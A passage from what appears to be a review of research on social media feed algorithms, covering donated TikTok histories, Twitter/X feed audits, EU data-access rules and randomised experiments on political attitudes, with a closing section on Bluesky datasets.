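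Zannettou and colleagues take this as a sign that TikTok's algorithm prioritizes time on the platform over videos people will finish. The evidence is weaker than it looks because everyone in the sample was still using TikTok when they joined the study, so people who had lost interest and left are missing. Only 26% of donors had a history that reached the 120th active day, and a rising average may partly reflect light users dropping out of it.

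### Where the 30% to 50% estimate comes from

Researchers often cite these donations for a later estimate, from *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024), that TikTok personalises 30% to 50% of its recommendations. The paper examined the first 1,000 videos for each of the 220 donors who had at least that many in their histories. It classed a video as an "exploit" recommendation if it had a visible link to the person's past activity, and as "explore" if it had none, as when the algorithm tests a new topic.

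A video counted as linked to a person's earlier activity if it met any one of seven rules. The first was that its creator had also made one of the previous 50 videos. Four more covered videos that shared a creator or a hashtag with one of those 50 that the person had liked or watched to the end. The last two covered videos with a hashtag from any video the person had ever saved as a favourite, and videos by creators the person followed.

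Some links arise by chance, because unrelated videos often carry the same popular hashtags. To measure this, the researchers randomly redistributed the first video in every donor's history among the donors, then did the same for the second video, and so on. Each shuffled history therefore contained videos that TikTok had chosen for other people, but the rules still marked about 20% of these videos as personalised.

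In the real histories, the rules marked slightly more than half. The top of the range, 50%, treats all of those videos as personalised. Subtracting the 20% that shuffling produces gives the bottom, 30%. The subtraction is a little too harsh, because chance can only add false links among videos that TikTok did not personalise. If TikTok personalises a share p of videos, the rules catch all of those, and chance marks a fifth of the rest, then:

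p + 0.2 × (1 − p) = 0.5, so p = 0.375

The true share could still lie outside the range. TikTok may recommend a video because similar users enjoyed it, and the rules would miss this if the video had no creator or hashtag in common with anything the person had seen. The rules may also attribute videos to the algorithm that the person went looking for, because the export does not separate For You from the feed of followed accounts.

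Vombatkere and colleagues also ran five automated accounts that watched, skipped, liked and followed at random. The rules marked 31% of the videos shown to these accounts, a higher share than in the shuffled histories and a much lower one than in the real histories. This order is expected if the rules detect personalisation.

Their conclusion that liking and following drive personalisation is less convincing. The 40 donors with the most personalised feeds had liked 14% of their videos, and the 40 with the least personalised feeds had liked 3%. Videos from followed creators made up 30% of the first group's histories and 2% of the second's. But the rules for identifying personalised videos already count likes and follows. Someone who likes many videos gives later ones more chances to match, so their feed would score as more personalised even if TikTok ignored likes. Mosnar and colleagues' experiments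 with controlled accounts pointed to watching instead. Donated histories are poorly suited to this question because people who like more videos also behave differently in other ways.

### Comparing two feeds of the same person

Like an impression log, a watch history covers only the feed a person had, so researchers have nothing to compare it with. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in a journal in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting two feeds from each person at the same moment.

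Between 11 and 27 February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a Chrome extension that copied the top of their algorithmic feed while an overlay kept them from reading it early. The researchers also used Twitter's API to fetch the newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated the first ten tweets from each feed, shuffled together. For each political tweet, they rated how far left or right it leaned, whether its author expressed hostility towards political opponents, and how it made them feel about their own side and the other. For every tweet, they rated the emotions it expressed and aroused, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

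Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary within the chronological feed. Tweets in the algorithmic feed scored 0.24 higher on both partisanship and hostility. If scores followed a bell curve, the average algorithmic tweet would be more partisan than about 59% of chronological ones. The difference in anger was larger, at 0.47 across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. After reading algorithmic tweets, people felt worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). The researchers also had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets and found the same overall pattern.

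Users rated the algorithm's tweets very slightly higher overall than chronological ones (0.06), but rated its political tweets lower (0.18). So Twitter's algorithm chose political tweets that people engaged with, or were predicted to engage with, even though the same people said they would rather not see them.

An obvious remedy is to rank by what people say they want. The researchers tried this by picking the ten tweets each person had rated highest among the 20 or so they had judged. This feed was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side hardly fell. But the pool was tiny, and the algorithm being tested had chosen half of it. A platform with thousands of tweets to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that were missing from this pool.

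The audit is good evidence about exposure, because it holds the person and the moment constant. It is much weaker evidence about polarisation, because participants reported their feelings straight after each tweet, so even feelings that faded within hours counted. Everyone also read tweets from both feeds mixed together, so the researchers had no group whose attitudes they could measure after weeks on only one feed. As in any comparison with a chronological feed, past recommendations had already influenced whom participants followed.

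*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* uses the same data to examine which accounts gained exposure from the algorithm. In a subset of 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants, matched on age, education and other traits, Elon Musk's account reached 94 people through the chronological feed and 179 through the algorithmic one. Right-leaning accounts as a group gained exposure and left-leaning ones lost it, regardless of the participant's politics. The right-leaning accounts' advantage disappeared once the analysis controlled for how agitating an account's tweets were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and whether Twitter had verified it.

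That result suggests that the algorithm did not reward accounts for being right-wing, but it does not show that the algorithm was neutral. Users still saw more of the right-wing accounts, because those accounts posted more of what the algorithm rewarded and because the platform's owner gave them attention. A regulator worried about what voters see would care about the total difference, and an engineer looking for a political rule in the code would care about the part that remains after the controls.

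The extension study of X by Wang and colleagues recorded more than 800,000 tweets in late 2023. The algorithmic feed drew on less extreme news sources, which were also marginally more reliable. The team had predicted more extreme sources, and the lower extremity seems at first to contradict Milli and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues classified the outlets behind news links, whereas Milli and colleagues asked readers about whole tweets, most of which need not link to any outlet. An algorithm could produce both results by removing links to partisan sites and adding angry tweets without links. X also changed a good deal between February and the end of 2023. The two sets of data agree that the algorithm mixed the two political sides more than people's own follows did. In the *Rabble-Rousers* analysis, people with the same politics had more accounts in common in their chronological feeds than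 in their algorithmic ones.

### Who volunteers

Donors are not representative of all users. Zannettou and colleagues aimed their advertisements at the United States, yet 52% of the donors who described themselves lived in Africa, perhaps because the payment was worth more there. Nine in ten were 34 or younger, and more than half had a university degree. Among Milli and colleagues' participants, 56% identified as Democrats and 53% were under 35, compared with 43% and 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. Participants also had to use Twitter several times a week and follow at least 50 people, which excluded casual users.

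How much a skewed sample matters depends on the claim. An average such as "TikTok users watch 27 minutes a day" applies only to people like the donors. A comparison between two feeds of the same person is safer, since the person's age and politics are the same in both. Milli and colleagues found more partisan and hostile tweets in the algorithmic feeds of both left-leaning and right-leaning participants, so the surplus of Democrats in the sample cannot have produced that result.

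The measured size of an effect can depend on who takes part. Suppose an algorithm adds ten hostile posts a day to a heavy user's feed and two to a light user's. If 80% of volunteers are heavy users, the study finds an average of 8.4 extra posts. If only 20% of all users are heavy users, the average for the platform is 3.6. Researchers can weight their sample to match the population on known traits, such as age and party. But they rarely know what share of all users are heavy users, and they cannot weight for a trait that nobody measured, such as willingness to let a stranger read one's feed.

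### Donated links and research interfaces

Exported web addresses are useful only if the posts still exist when researchers look them up. Zannettou and colleagues could retrieve details for 83.4% of the videos in their files, and the missing videos are unlikely to be a random sample. From 8 January to 25 February 2025, during the German election campaign, Bekavac and Mayer (2026, *Platforms' Research API Data Access*) recorded what TikTok recommended to an account they controlled. On 4 March, 79% of the non-political posts were still online, compared with 54% of the political ones.

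Losses like these would distort a study of political exposure. If 100 of the 1,000 videos in a donor's history were political, about 54 of them and 712 of the other 900 would remain, so the political share would appear to be 7% instead of 10%. Sock puppets avoid this problem, as do extensions that save each post as it appears.

Researchers used to fill such gaps through the platforms' APIs, which let outside programs request data. X withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). The change at X also makes the Milli audit hard to repeat, since it used Twitter's API to get the chronological feed. Meta and TikTok now offer research APIs to approved academics, and Bekavac and Mayer tested how much of a real feed these return.

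Between July and November 2024, during the American election, the researchers collected more than 4,000 posts using two controlled accounts, one on TikTok and one on Instagram's Explore feed. Between March and June 2025, they searched for the same posts through the official interfaces.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts in the feed that the interface returned | about 75% | about 50% |
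| Share of the data fields sent to the browser that the interface included | 17% | 42% |

Most of the Instagram loss came from a rule about account size. For much of the study, Meta gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, and 49% of the posts in the feed came from smaller accounts. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The 100-follower threshold would exclude only 2.5% of the same posts, so the 50% figure reflects a rule that Meta has since dropped. It still shows that a platform can change which posts count as public by changing a threshold.

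Other losses are harder to fix. Both interfaces lag behind the live platform, by up to two days on TikTok and up to four for new accounts on Meta's services, so a post that disappears quickly never enters them. Neither includes live broadcasts or stories, which disappear after a day. TikTok also omits videos by users under 18. Both companies require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer on the platform. Between a third and two fifths of the TikTok posts that disappeared had already passed 100,000 plays.

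The figures for data fields deserve less weight because the TikTok figure comes from an earlier comparison, made in July 2023, and the Instagram figure comes from a single post. Nobody outside the companies knows what many of the fields mean, and some may be useless. But several have names that suggest warnings, fact-checks or limits on sharing, and researchers need these fields to find out whether a platform restricted a post.

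Donated Instagram data is also hard to use with Meta's interface, which gives every post a new identifier and does not accept Instagram's own links or post numbers. Researchers therefore cannot look up the posts on a donor's list directly. Bekavac and Mayer had to match posts through bulk searches and check doubtful cases by hand. TikTok's interface accepts TikTok's own video numbers, so researchers can look up donated videos directly.

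Even an interface that returned every post could not replace the platform's impression logs, because it would report a video's total views but not who saw it.

### Access under Article 40

In the European Union, researchers can request those logs under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The article covers platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. The Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list in August 2026 (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), published by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes the two routes for getting access. The regulator handles most requests because most of the large platforms have their European base in Ireland.

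Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data, and Meta and TikTok offer research interfaces to meet their duty to provide it. The Act does not clearly define "publicly accessible", so each company uses its own definition. The European Commission has preliminarily found both companies in breach. It also fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers. On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

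Impression logs fall under Article 40(4), which covers data that is not public. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which orders the platform to hand over the data if it approves the application. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, show that they can keep the data secure, and explain how the work would help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections. They need a separate application for each platform.

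The online portal for applications opened on 28 October 2025. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) is one team's account of applying for TikTok data that same day. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven conditions, including proof that the applicants qualified as researchers and were free of commercial interests. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, so unfamiliarity with the rules does little to explain the rejection.

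*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that the Commission and national regulators met the platforms in May 2026 to prepare for vetted researchers' first requests for data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a conference talk given on 16 September by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. According to these notes, no requests had yet been approved, and regulators were putting applicants through several rounds of questions before considering approval. Besides logs, researchers have asked for the results of the platforms' own A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions of a feed and compare what they do.

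## Randomised experiments on people's own feeds

Donated records can show what was in a person's feed, but not what that person would have thought if they had seen a different one. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to different feeds.

### What random assignment does and what it costs

Suppose that people who use an algorithmic feed score 60 on a scale of conservative opinion, and people who use a chronological feed score 50. The gap has two parts:

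difference between the groups = effect of the feed + difference that would exist anyway

If the algorithmic users would have scored 56 on a chronological feed, the feed accounts for four points and selection bias for six. Researchers can't observe that 56, so they can't split the gap using these scores alone. When a coin toss assigns the feeds, selection bias is zero on average, because a conservative is as likely as a liberal to get the algorithmic feed. Traits that nobody thought to measure are also balanced on average. Any particular set of tosses still leaves some chance differences between the groups, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with their data.

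Halving that interval takes about four times as many participants, so detecting small effects requires thousands of people. They have to agree to take part, use the feed they get and come back for the final survey, which in practice limits most experiments to weeks. Milli and colleagues point out that, because only the participants' feeds change, an experiment also misses any effect an algorithm has by changing what people post.

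These experiments also require a way to change the feed. Anyone who runs a feed on Bluesky can randomise what it shows, but to study the large platforms researchers have had to use an existing setting, the company's help, a browser extension or an imitation of the platform.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

X lets users choose between an algorithmic feed, For You, and a chronological one, Following. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used this setting without the company's involvement. The polling firm YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its American panel in July 2023. Of those who used X at least several times a month, 6,043 completed a first survey and 4,965 completed a second about seven weeks later.

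The first survey recorded which feed each person already used. The algorithmic feed, X's default, was used by 76%, and the other 24% used the chronological one. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds with equal probability and paid them $2.50 for staying on it and returning for the second survey. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, comparing those assigned to switch with those assigned to stay measures the effect of turning the algorithm on. The same comparison among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed measures the effect of turning it off.

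Some participants did not stick to the feed they were assigned. Compliance was 89% among those whose browsers the researchers could check, and 85% according to participants themselves. Gauthier and colleagues still compared everyone by assigned feed. This "intention-to-treat" comparison keeps the groups random, which matters because people who ignore instructions may be unusual in other ways, but it tends to understate the effect of using the feed. Estimates for those who complied were very similar.

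| Outcome | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Effect of switching on, in points (95% interval) | Effect of switching off, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9* |
| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0* |
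| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8* |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The intervals are wide, so the effect on opinions about the Trump investigations could be below one point or as high as ten. The evidence is stronger when all the questions on policy and current events are combined into a single index. Switching the algorithm on moved that index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21). An equal and opposite effect from switching it off would be about −0.12, but the index moved by 0.02, and the published P value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. The group of users who started on the algorithmic feed was larger, and large enough to detect a reversal of that size, so a lack of data does not explain why switching on had an effect and switching off did not.

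Neither switch affected an index of partisanship and affective polarisation (−0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off). This null result is precise overall, but not for Republicans and independents, who accounted for the shift in opinions while Democrats' views barely changed. The index covers only 3,337 participants, apparently because independents have no party of their own to feel warm towards. Most of them (2,278) were Democrats, so an increase in affective polarisation among Republicans alone could be hard to see in the average. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small for reliable comparisons between subgroups.

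### Why switching off changed so little

To find out what the algorithm was doing, the researchers offered participants extra money to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts of each feed. 784 people did so in the first survey and 599 in the second. The language model Llama 3 classified the posts.

Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 11% of them, against 27% in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed had larger shares of posts from political activists (27% against 22%) and entertainment accounts (52% against 42%). It also had more conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%) and slightly more liberal ones (33% against 32%), so the feeds of this mostly non-Republican sample remained far more liberal than conservative. The tilt toward conservative posts was modest, but *Using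 AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* measured one in the same direction with controlled accounts a year later.

As with the right-leaning accounts in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, the tilt need not come from a rule that favours conservatives. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University, told Science Media Centre Spain in *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes engaging political content, which in that setting happened to be conservative. The experiment can't test his explanation.

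Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect lasts because people follow accounts they discover through the algorithm. They collected lists of the accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among the 556 who had started on the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithm were 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts. They also followed more activist accounts, and this increase was entirely in conservative ones. They did not follow more liberal accounts or news outlets. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on whom people followed.

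New follows also change the chronological feed. After people had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds was 9 points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than among people who had never switched. This is evidence from real users of the problem that Lum and Lazovich illustrated with their toy platform, and it could explain why switching off the algorithm changed so little.

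The mechanism is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Nature Asia's press summary, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), describes the effects as persisting after users return to a chronological feed, but no participant was assigned to switch the algorithmic feed on and then off. The people who switched it on and the people who switched it off were separate groups who had chosen different feeds before the study began.

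Chronological users were slightly older, more often white and university-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits, and the asymmetry remained. They accept that unmeasured traits could still explain it. People who choose the chronological setting may, for example, want more control over what they read and also react differently to unfamiliar posts. Random assignment guards against such differences only when comparing users within the same group.

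After seven weeks, 42.5% of the priorities of people newly switched to the algorithm were Republican ones, compared with 43.3% among people who had used it all along. The figures for Zelensky were 40.9% and 41.0%. This is consistent with an effect that appears within weeks and then levels off, although people who had chosen different feeds might have differed anyway. A better test would put chronological users on the algorithm and then switch a random half of them back.

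### Meta's experiment during the 2020 election

Before the X experiment, the main evidence on switching off the feed algorithm came from Meta, which let outside academics study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users from the default algorithmic feeds to chronological ones from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

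The switch led people to spend much less time on both platforms and to see more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Sources that shared the user's politics supplied 48.1% of the feed instead of 53.7%. Yet affective polarisation, issue polarisation and political knowledge did not change detectably.

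A companion experiment changed the mix of sources instead of the order of posts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports that showing 23,377 users about a third less content from politically like-minded sources had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including affective polarisation.

Guess and colleagues concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects", a phrase that Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) quoted to support its argument. Whether the conclusion is right depends on what counts as modest. Cunningham (2023), in a post on the Meta experiments, notes that they could detect effects on affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 standard deviations, and that participants answered the questions after six weeks on average. Affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years,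 or just under 0.03 a year. The smallest effect the study could reliably detect was therefore about equal to one year of that growth.

Cunningham's rough guess is that years of exposure, shared with friends and family, could have an effect ten or twenty times as large as the experiments would measure. The guess shows how little the null result excludes, but it is not evidence that social media polarises people, and Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation. American polarisation was growing long before social media. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to be online, and other countries with the same platforms show no consistent rise.

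### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

In the weeks around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its systems, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment used Facebook's algorithmic feed as its comparison, so the comparison changed while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Guess and colleagues had not reported this.

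Using a separate Meta dataset of links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% from election day until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 items for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had removed 24% of the untrustworthy content the algorithm normally showed, that figure would normally have been about 78, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%.

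That calculation assumes that the changes caused the whole fall and were in place throughout the experiment, but only the last seven of the experiment's thirteen weeks came after the election. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy content differently, and a wave of election rumours may have hidden part of the changes' effect. Even on this generous estimate, Facebook's ordinary algorithm showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed did, so the criticism affects the size of that difference more than its direction.

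Its bearing on attitudes is harder to judge. Guess and colleagues warned that a different ranking system might have given different results, and if Facebook's feed was calmer than usual, the experiment could have missed a polarising effect of the ordinary algorithm. But participants answered the attitude questions in early November, on average about six weeks into the experiment, so much of what they had seen came before the post-election period. Knowing when Facebook made each change would help to settle this, but according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*, a leaked congressional memo describes only 12 of the 63 measures, and the full list is not public.

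Michael Wagner, whom the project had appointed to observe its independence, told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not widely discussed the changes, Courthouse News reported. Iyer quotes Wagner as saying that the studies were rigorous but that Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Meta maintains in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had full independence and received no pay from the company. Both accounts can be true, because the company could have known things about the control group that the academics did not consider, even if nobody altered a result. Independent experiments have a similar problem, since X could have changed its algorithm in the summer of 2023 without Gauthier and colleagues noticing.

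### Rewired recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

Researchers who build an imitation platform can control the comparison feed. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, published in 2025, participants watched real YouTube videos on a site that resembled YouTube. They began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. For a randomly chosen half of participants, three of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched, while for the rest, two agreed and two disagreed.

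The team recruited 8,883 people for four studies between 2021 and 2024, and the three main studies included 6,044 after exclusions. Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, they raised the share of liberal videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Attitudes hardly changed, and the slanted algorithm's only significant effects on them were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who started with a conservative video, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Both shifts occurred in the same study. There was no consistent effect on affective polarisation.

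The experiment could detect persuasion, because moderates' opinions shifted slightly depending on whether their first video was liberal or conservative. In the fourth study, participants could not choose their videos. The researchers played them sequences that either became more extreme or did not, and the increase in extremity made no difference. This is good evidence against the idea that a single evening of slanted suggestions radicalises people.

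The experiment provides much less evidence about a real YouTube account. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, and the recommendations were not based on their viewing history. People taking a paid survey on the minimum wage may also watch less attentively than people who open YouTube out of interest. The researchers argue that 23 minutes is long compared with most persuasion experiments, whose median exposure in one journal was 101 seconds, but the claim under test concerns exposure over months or years.

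### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching a feed from algorithmic to chronological changes many things at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only people's exposure to posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes. *Science* published the study in 2025.

The researchers recruited 1,256 American X users, all Democrats or Republicans, in July and August 2024. A browser extension intercepted each person's For You feed and sent it to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

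Re-ranking lasted a week and followed three days without any change. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feed order was unchanged. Exposure to hostile posts fell by 91% in the first experiment and rose by 23% in the second.

At the end of the week, participants rated their warmth towards people in the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with roughly three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation. The effects did not differ detectably between parties, and 74% of participants noticed no impact on their experience of X. Surveys inside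 the feed also showed changes in anger and sadness, but these had faded by the final survey.

Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be tiny. Oddly, a 23% increase in hostile posts had as large an effect as a 91% reduction. That could be due to chance, or to the added posts coming from other participants' feeds. The main measure covered only feelings towards the other party. If affective polarisation is defined as the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the other, the result concerns only half of it. The researchers did not survey participants again a month later.

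Still, two experiments that changed exposure in opposite directions also changed feelings in opposite directions, which is unlikely to have happened by chance. The study shows that a feed can affect hostility between parties. It does not show how much X's own algorithm does so, because it compared X's feed with one the researchers had designed, not with a chronological one.

### Why the results differ

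| Experiment | Change to the feed | Time before attitudes were surveyed | Policy opinions | Feelings between parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching on | Chronological to algorithmic | 7 weeks | More conservative | No change |
| Gauthier and colleagues, switching off | Algorithmic to chronological | 7 weeks | No change | No change |
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithmic to chronological | About 6 weeks on average | No change | No change |
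| YouTube imitation | Balanced to slanted recommendations | Average of 23 minutes' viewing | Almost no change | No consistent change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or up | 1 week | Not reported | Warmer or colder by 2 to 2.5 degrees |

The Meta and X experiments seem to conflict largely because they made different comparisons. Guess and colleagues took people off a default algorithm that they had presumably used for years. Gauthier and colleagues also switched the algorithm off for some X users, and neither team found an effect from doing so. The effect on X appeared when people who had avoided the algorithm started using it, and Meta's experiment had no such group. Its null result might mean that Facebook's algorithm never influenced opinions, or that it had already done so and the influence persisted through the accounts and pages people followed.

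An experiment in 2018 removed the feed altogether by paying people to leave Facebook for a month, and reported that political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Cunningham found that this result depended heavily on a question about how often people had seen news that explained each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halved and was no longer significant. The study's two measures of affective polarisation showed no significant change either.

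What changed in the feed explains the results better than how long the change lasted. The YouTube sessions were surely too short to represent years of viewing, but one week of re-ranking changed feelings towards opponents and six weeks of a chronological feed on Facebook did not. In the one-week experiment, Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all hostile posts and left the rest of the feed in place. The chronological feed nearly halved uncivil content but also increased political and untrustworthy content, and the opposing effects may have cancelled out.

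The outcomes also differ in how settled they are. A person can form a view on a prosecution in the news within weeks, but party loyalty and dislike of the other party have usually had decades to settle. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is why their experiment changed opinions but not polarisation. The re-ranking result shows that such feelings can change, though that experiment used posts chosen for their hostility and asked people about opponents immediately after a week of these posts.

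Platforms differ most visibly in how much politics they show. Political posts made up about 14% of what Facebook users saw in the 2020 control group and 5% on Instagram, according to Cunningham's summary. In the X experiment they made up 47% of the chronological feed and 50% of the algorithmic one. The studies defined political posts differently, and YouGov's panel probably contains many people who like politics, but a gap that large gives X's ranking many more chances to affect political opinions. The Facebook experiment ran during the 2020 campaign, while the X experiment ran in a summer less than a year after Elon Musk bought the platform. No one has yet run the same experiment on both platforms at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the platform rather than the timing.

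## What the Bluesky dataset records and what it lacks

Bluesky, where users can build feeds for one another, was invite-only from February 2023 and opened to everyone a year later. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports that it has more than 45 million users and 100,000 custom feeds.

Much activity on Bluesky is public, so several teams have copied large parts of it. In *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight*, Failla and Rossetti (2024) published a dataset with the posts of about four million accounts, which they describe as "ground-truth data for studying the effects of content exposure". To fit that description, the data would have to show what people saw, but Bluesky makes public only part of what happens when someone opens a feed.

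### How a feed generator works

A feed generator is a program that answers requests with lists of posts. Bluesky's *Custom Feeds*, a guide for developers, sets out the steps:

1. A user opens a feed, and the app asks Bluesky's central server for it.
2. The central server finds the server that runs the feed's program and sends it a request carrying the user's digital signature, so the feed's operator can tell who is asking.
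3. The program returns a list of post addresses, without any text or pictures.
4. The central server fills in the text, author and like count of each post, and the app displays them.

The operator alone decides how the program picks posts. Most operators listen to the firehose, a live stream of everything people publish on the network, and store the addresses of posts that fit a rule. A gardening feed might keep posts containing certain words, and a community feed might keep everything its listed members write. Bluesky says operators can usually discard posts after 48 hours.

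Most custom feeds select posts but hardly rank them, which makes them closer to a saved search than to X's For You. In *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, Balduf, Tyson and colleagues (2024) found that one free tool, Skyfeed, hosted 86% of custom feeds in spring 2024. Only 0.09% were personalised, though these were among the most popular. In January 2026, Zhou and colleagues found that about 15% of feeds did not show posts in time order.

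Operators can also change a feed's rule without telling anyone. One creator told Zhou and colleagues about turning a joke feed into one about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it on their home screens. A record that someone liked a feed in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of what the feed showed them in 2024.

Two feeds matter more to most users than any of these. Following, the default, is chronological. Discover, which Bluesky runs itself, uses an algorithm to show posts that are popular in the user's network.

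### How Failla and Rossetti collected the data

Failla and Rossetti began with the followers of Bluesky's official account, then collected the followers of those followers, and continued until they found no new accounts. This took place from 25 February to 2 March 2024. Between 19 and 21 March, they also looked up whom each of these users followed, which brought the total to 4,099,699 accounts. They downloaded those accounts' posts at the same time, along with the posts in 11 feeds picked by hand from the most popular ones. They waited until 23 to 25 April to collect likes, so that posts had time to receive most of them.

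| Record | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, replies and reposts | 235.6 million | Text, time to the minute, language, number of likes, and links to the post that it answers or shares |
| Follows | 144.6 million | Who follows whom, without dates |
| Posts in the 11 feeds | 168,563 | The same details, with the name of the feed |
| Likes on those posts | 4,895,318 | Who liked which post, and when |
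| Feed likes | 18,324 | Who liked which feed, and when |

The researchers estimated that their dataset covered about 81% of all accounts, based on the five million that Bluesky had announced on 22 February. The network was growing fast, and a public list from 26 March held 5.28 million accounts, according to Quelle and Bovet (2025) in *Bluesky*. Using that total, coverage was about 78%.

The missing fifth of the network's accounts is not random. The crawl could find only accounts that followed, or were followed by, someone in the sample, so it probably missed many newcomers and people who signed up and never came back. This matters little for studying what active users wrote, but it makes the data a poor basis for estimating what share of sign-ups became active.

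### What "complete" means

For each account the dataset covers, Failla and Rossetti collected every post made between 17 February 2023 and 18 March 2024 that was still online when they looked. They left out pictures and the few posts with impossible dates, which occur because Bluesky lets software set a post's date.

Many of these histories are empty because 42% of the accounts had never posted. The other 2.4 million had a median of eight posts and an average of 99, so a small group wrote most of the posts. Someone who read Bluesky every day but never wrote, reposted or liked anything appears only as a number in the list of follows.

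The histories are also complete only for posts. The dataset gives the number of likes on every post but identifies who liked it only if the post was in one of the 11 feeds. Quelle and Bovet counted 771 million likes on the whole network up to May 2024, so the 4.9 million likes in the dataset are about 0.6% of the total.

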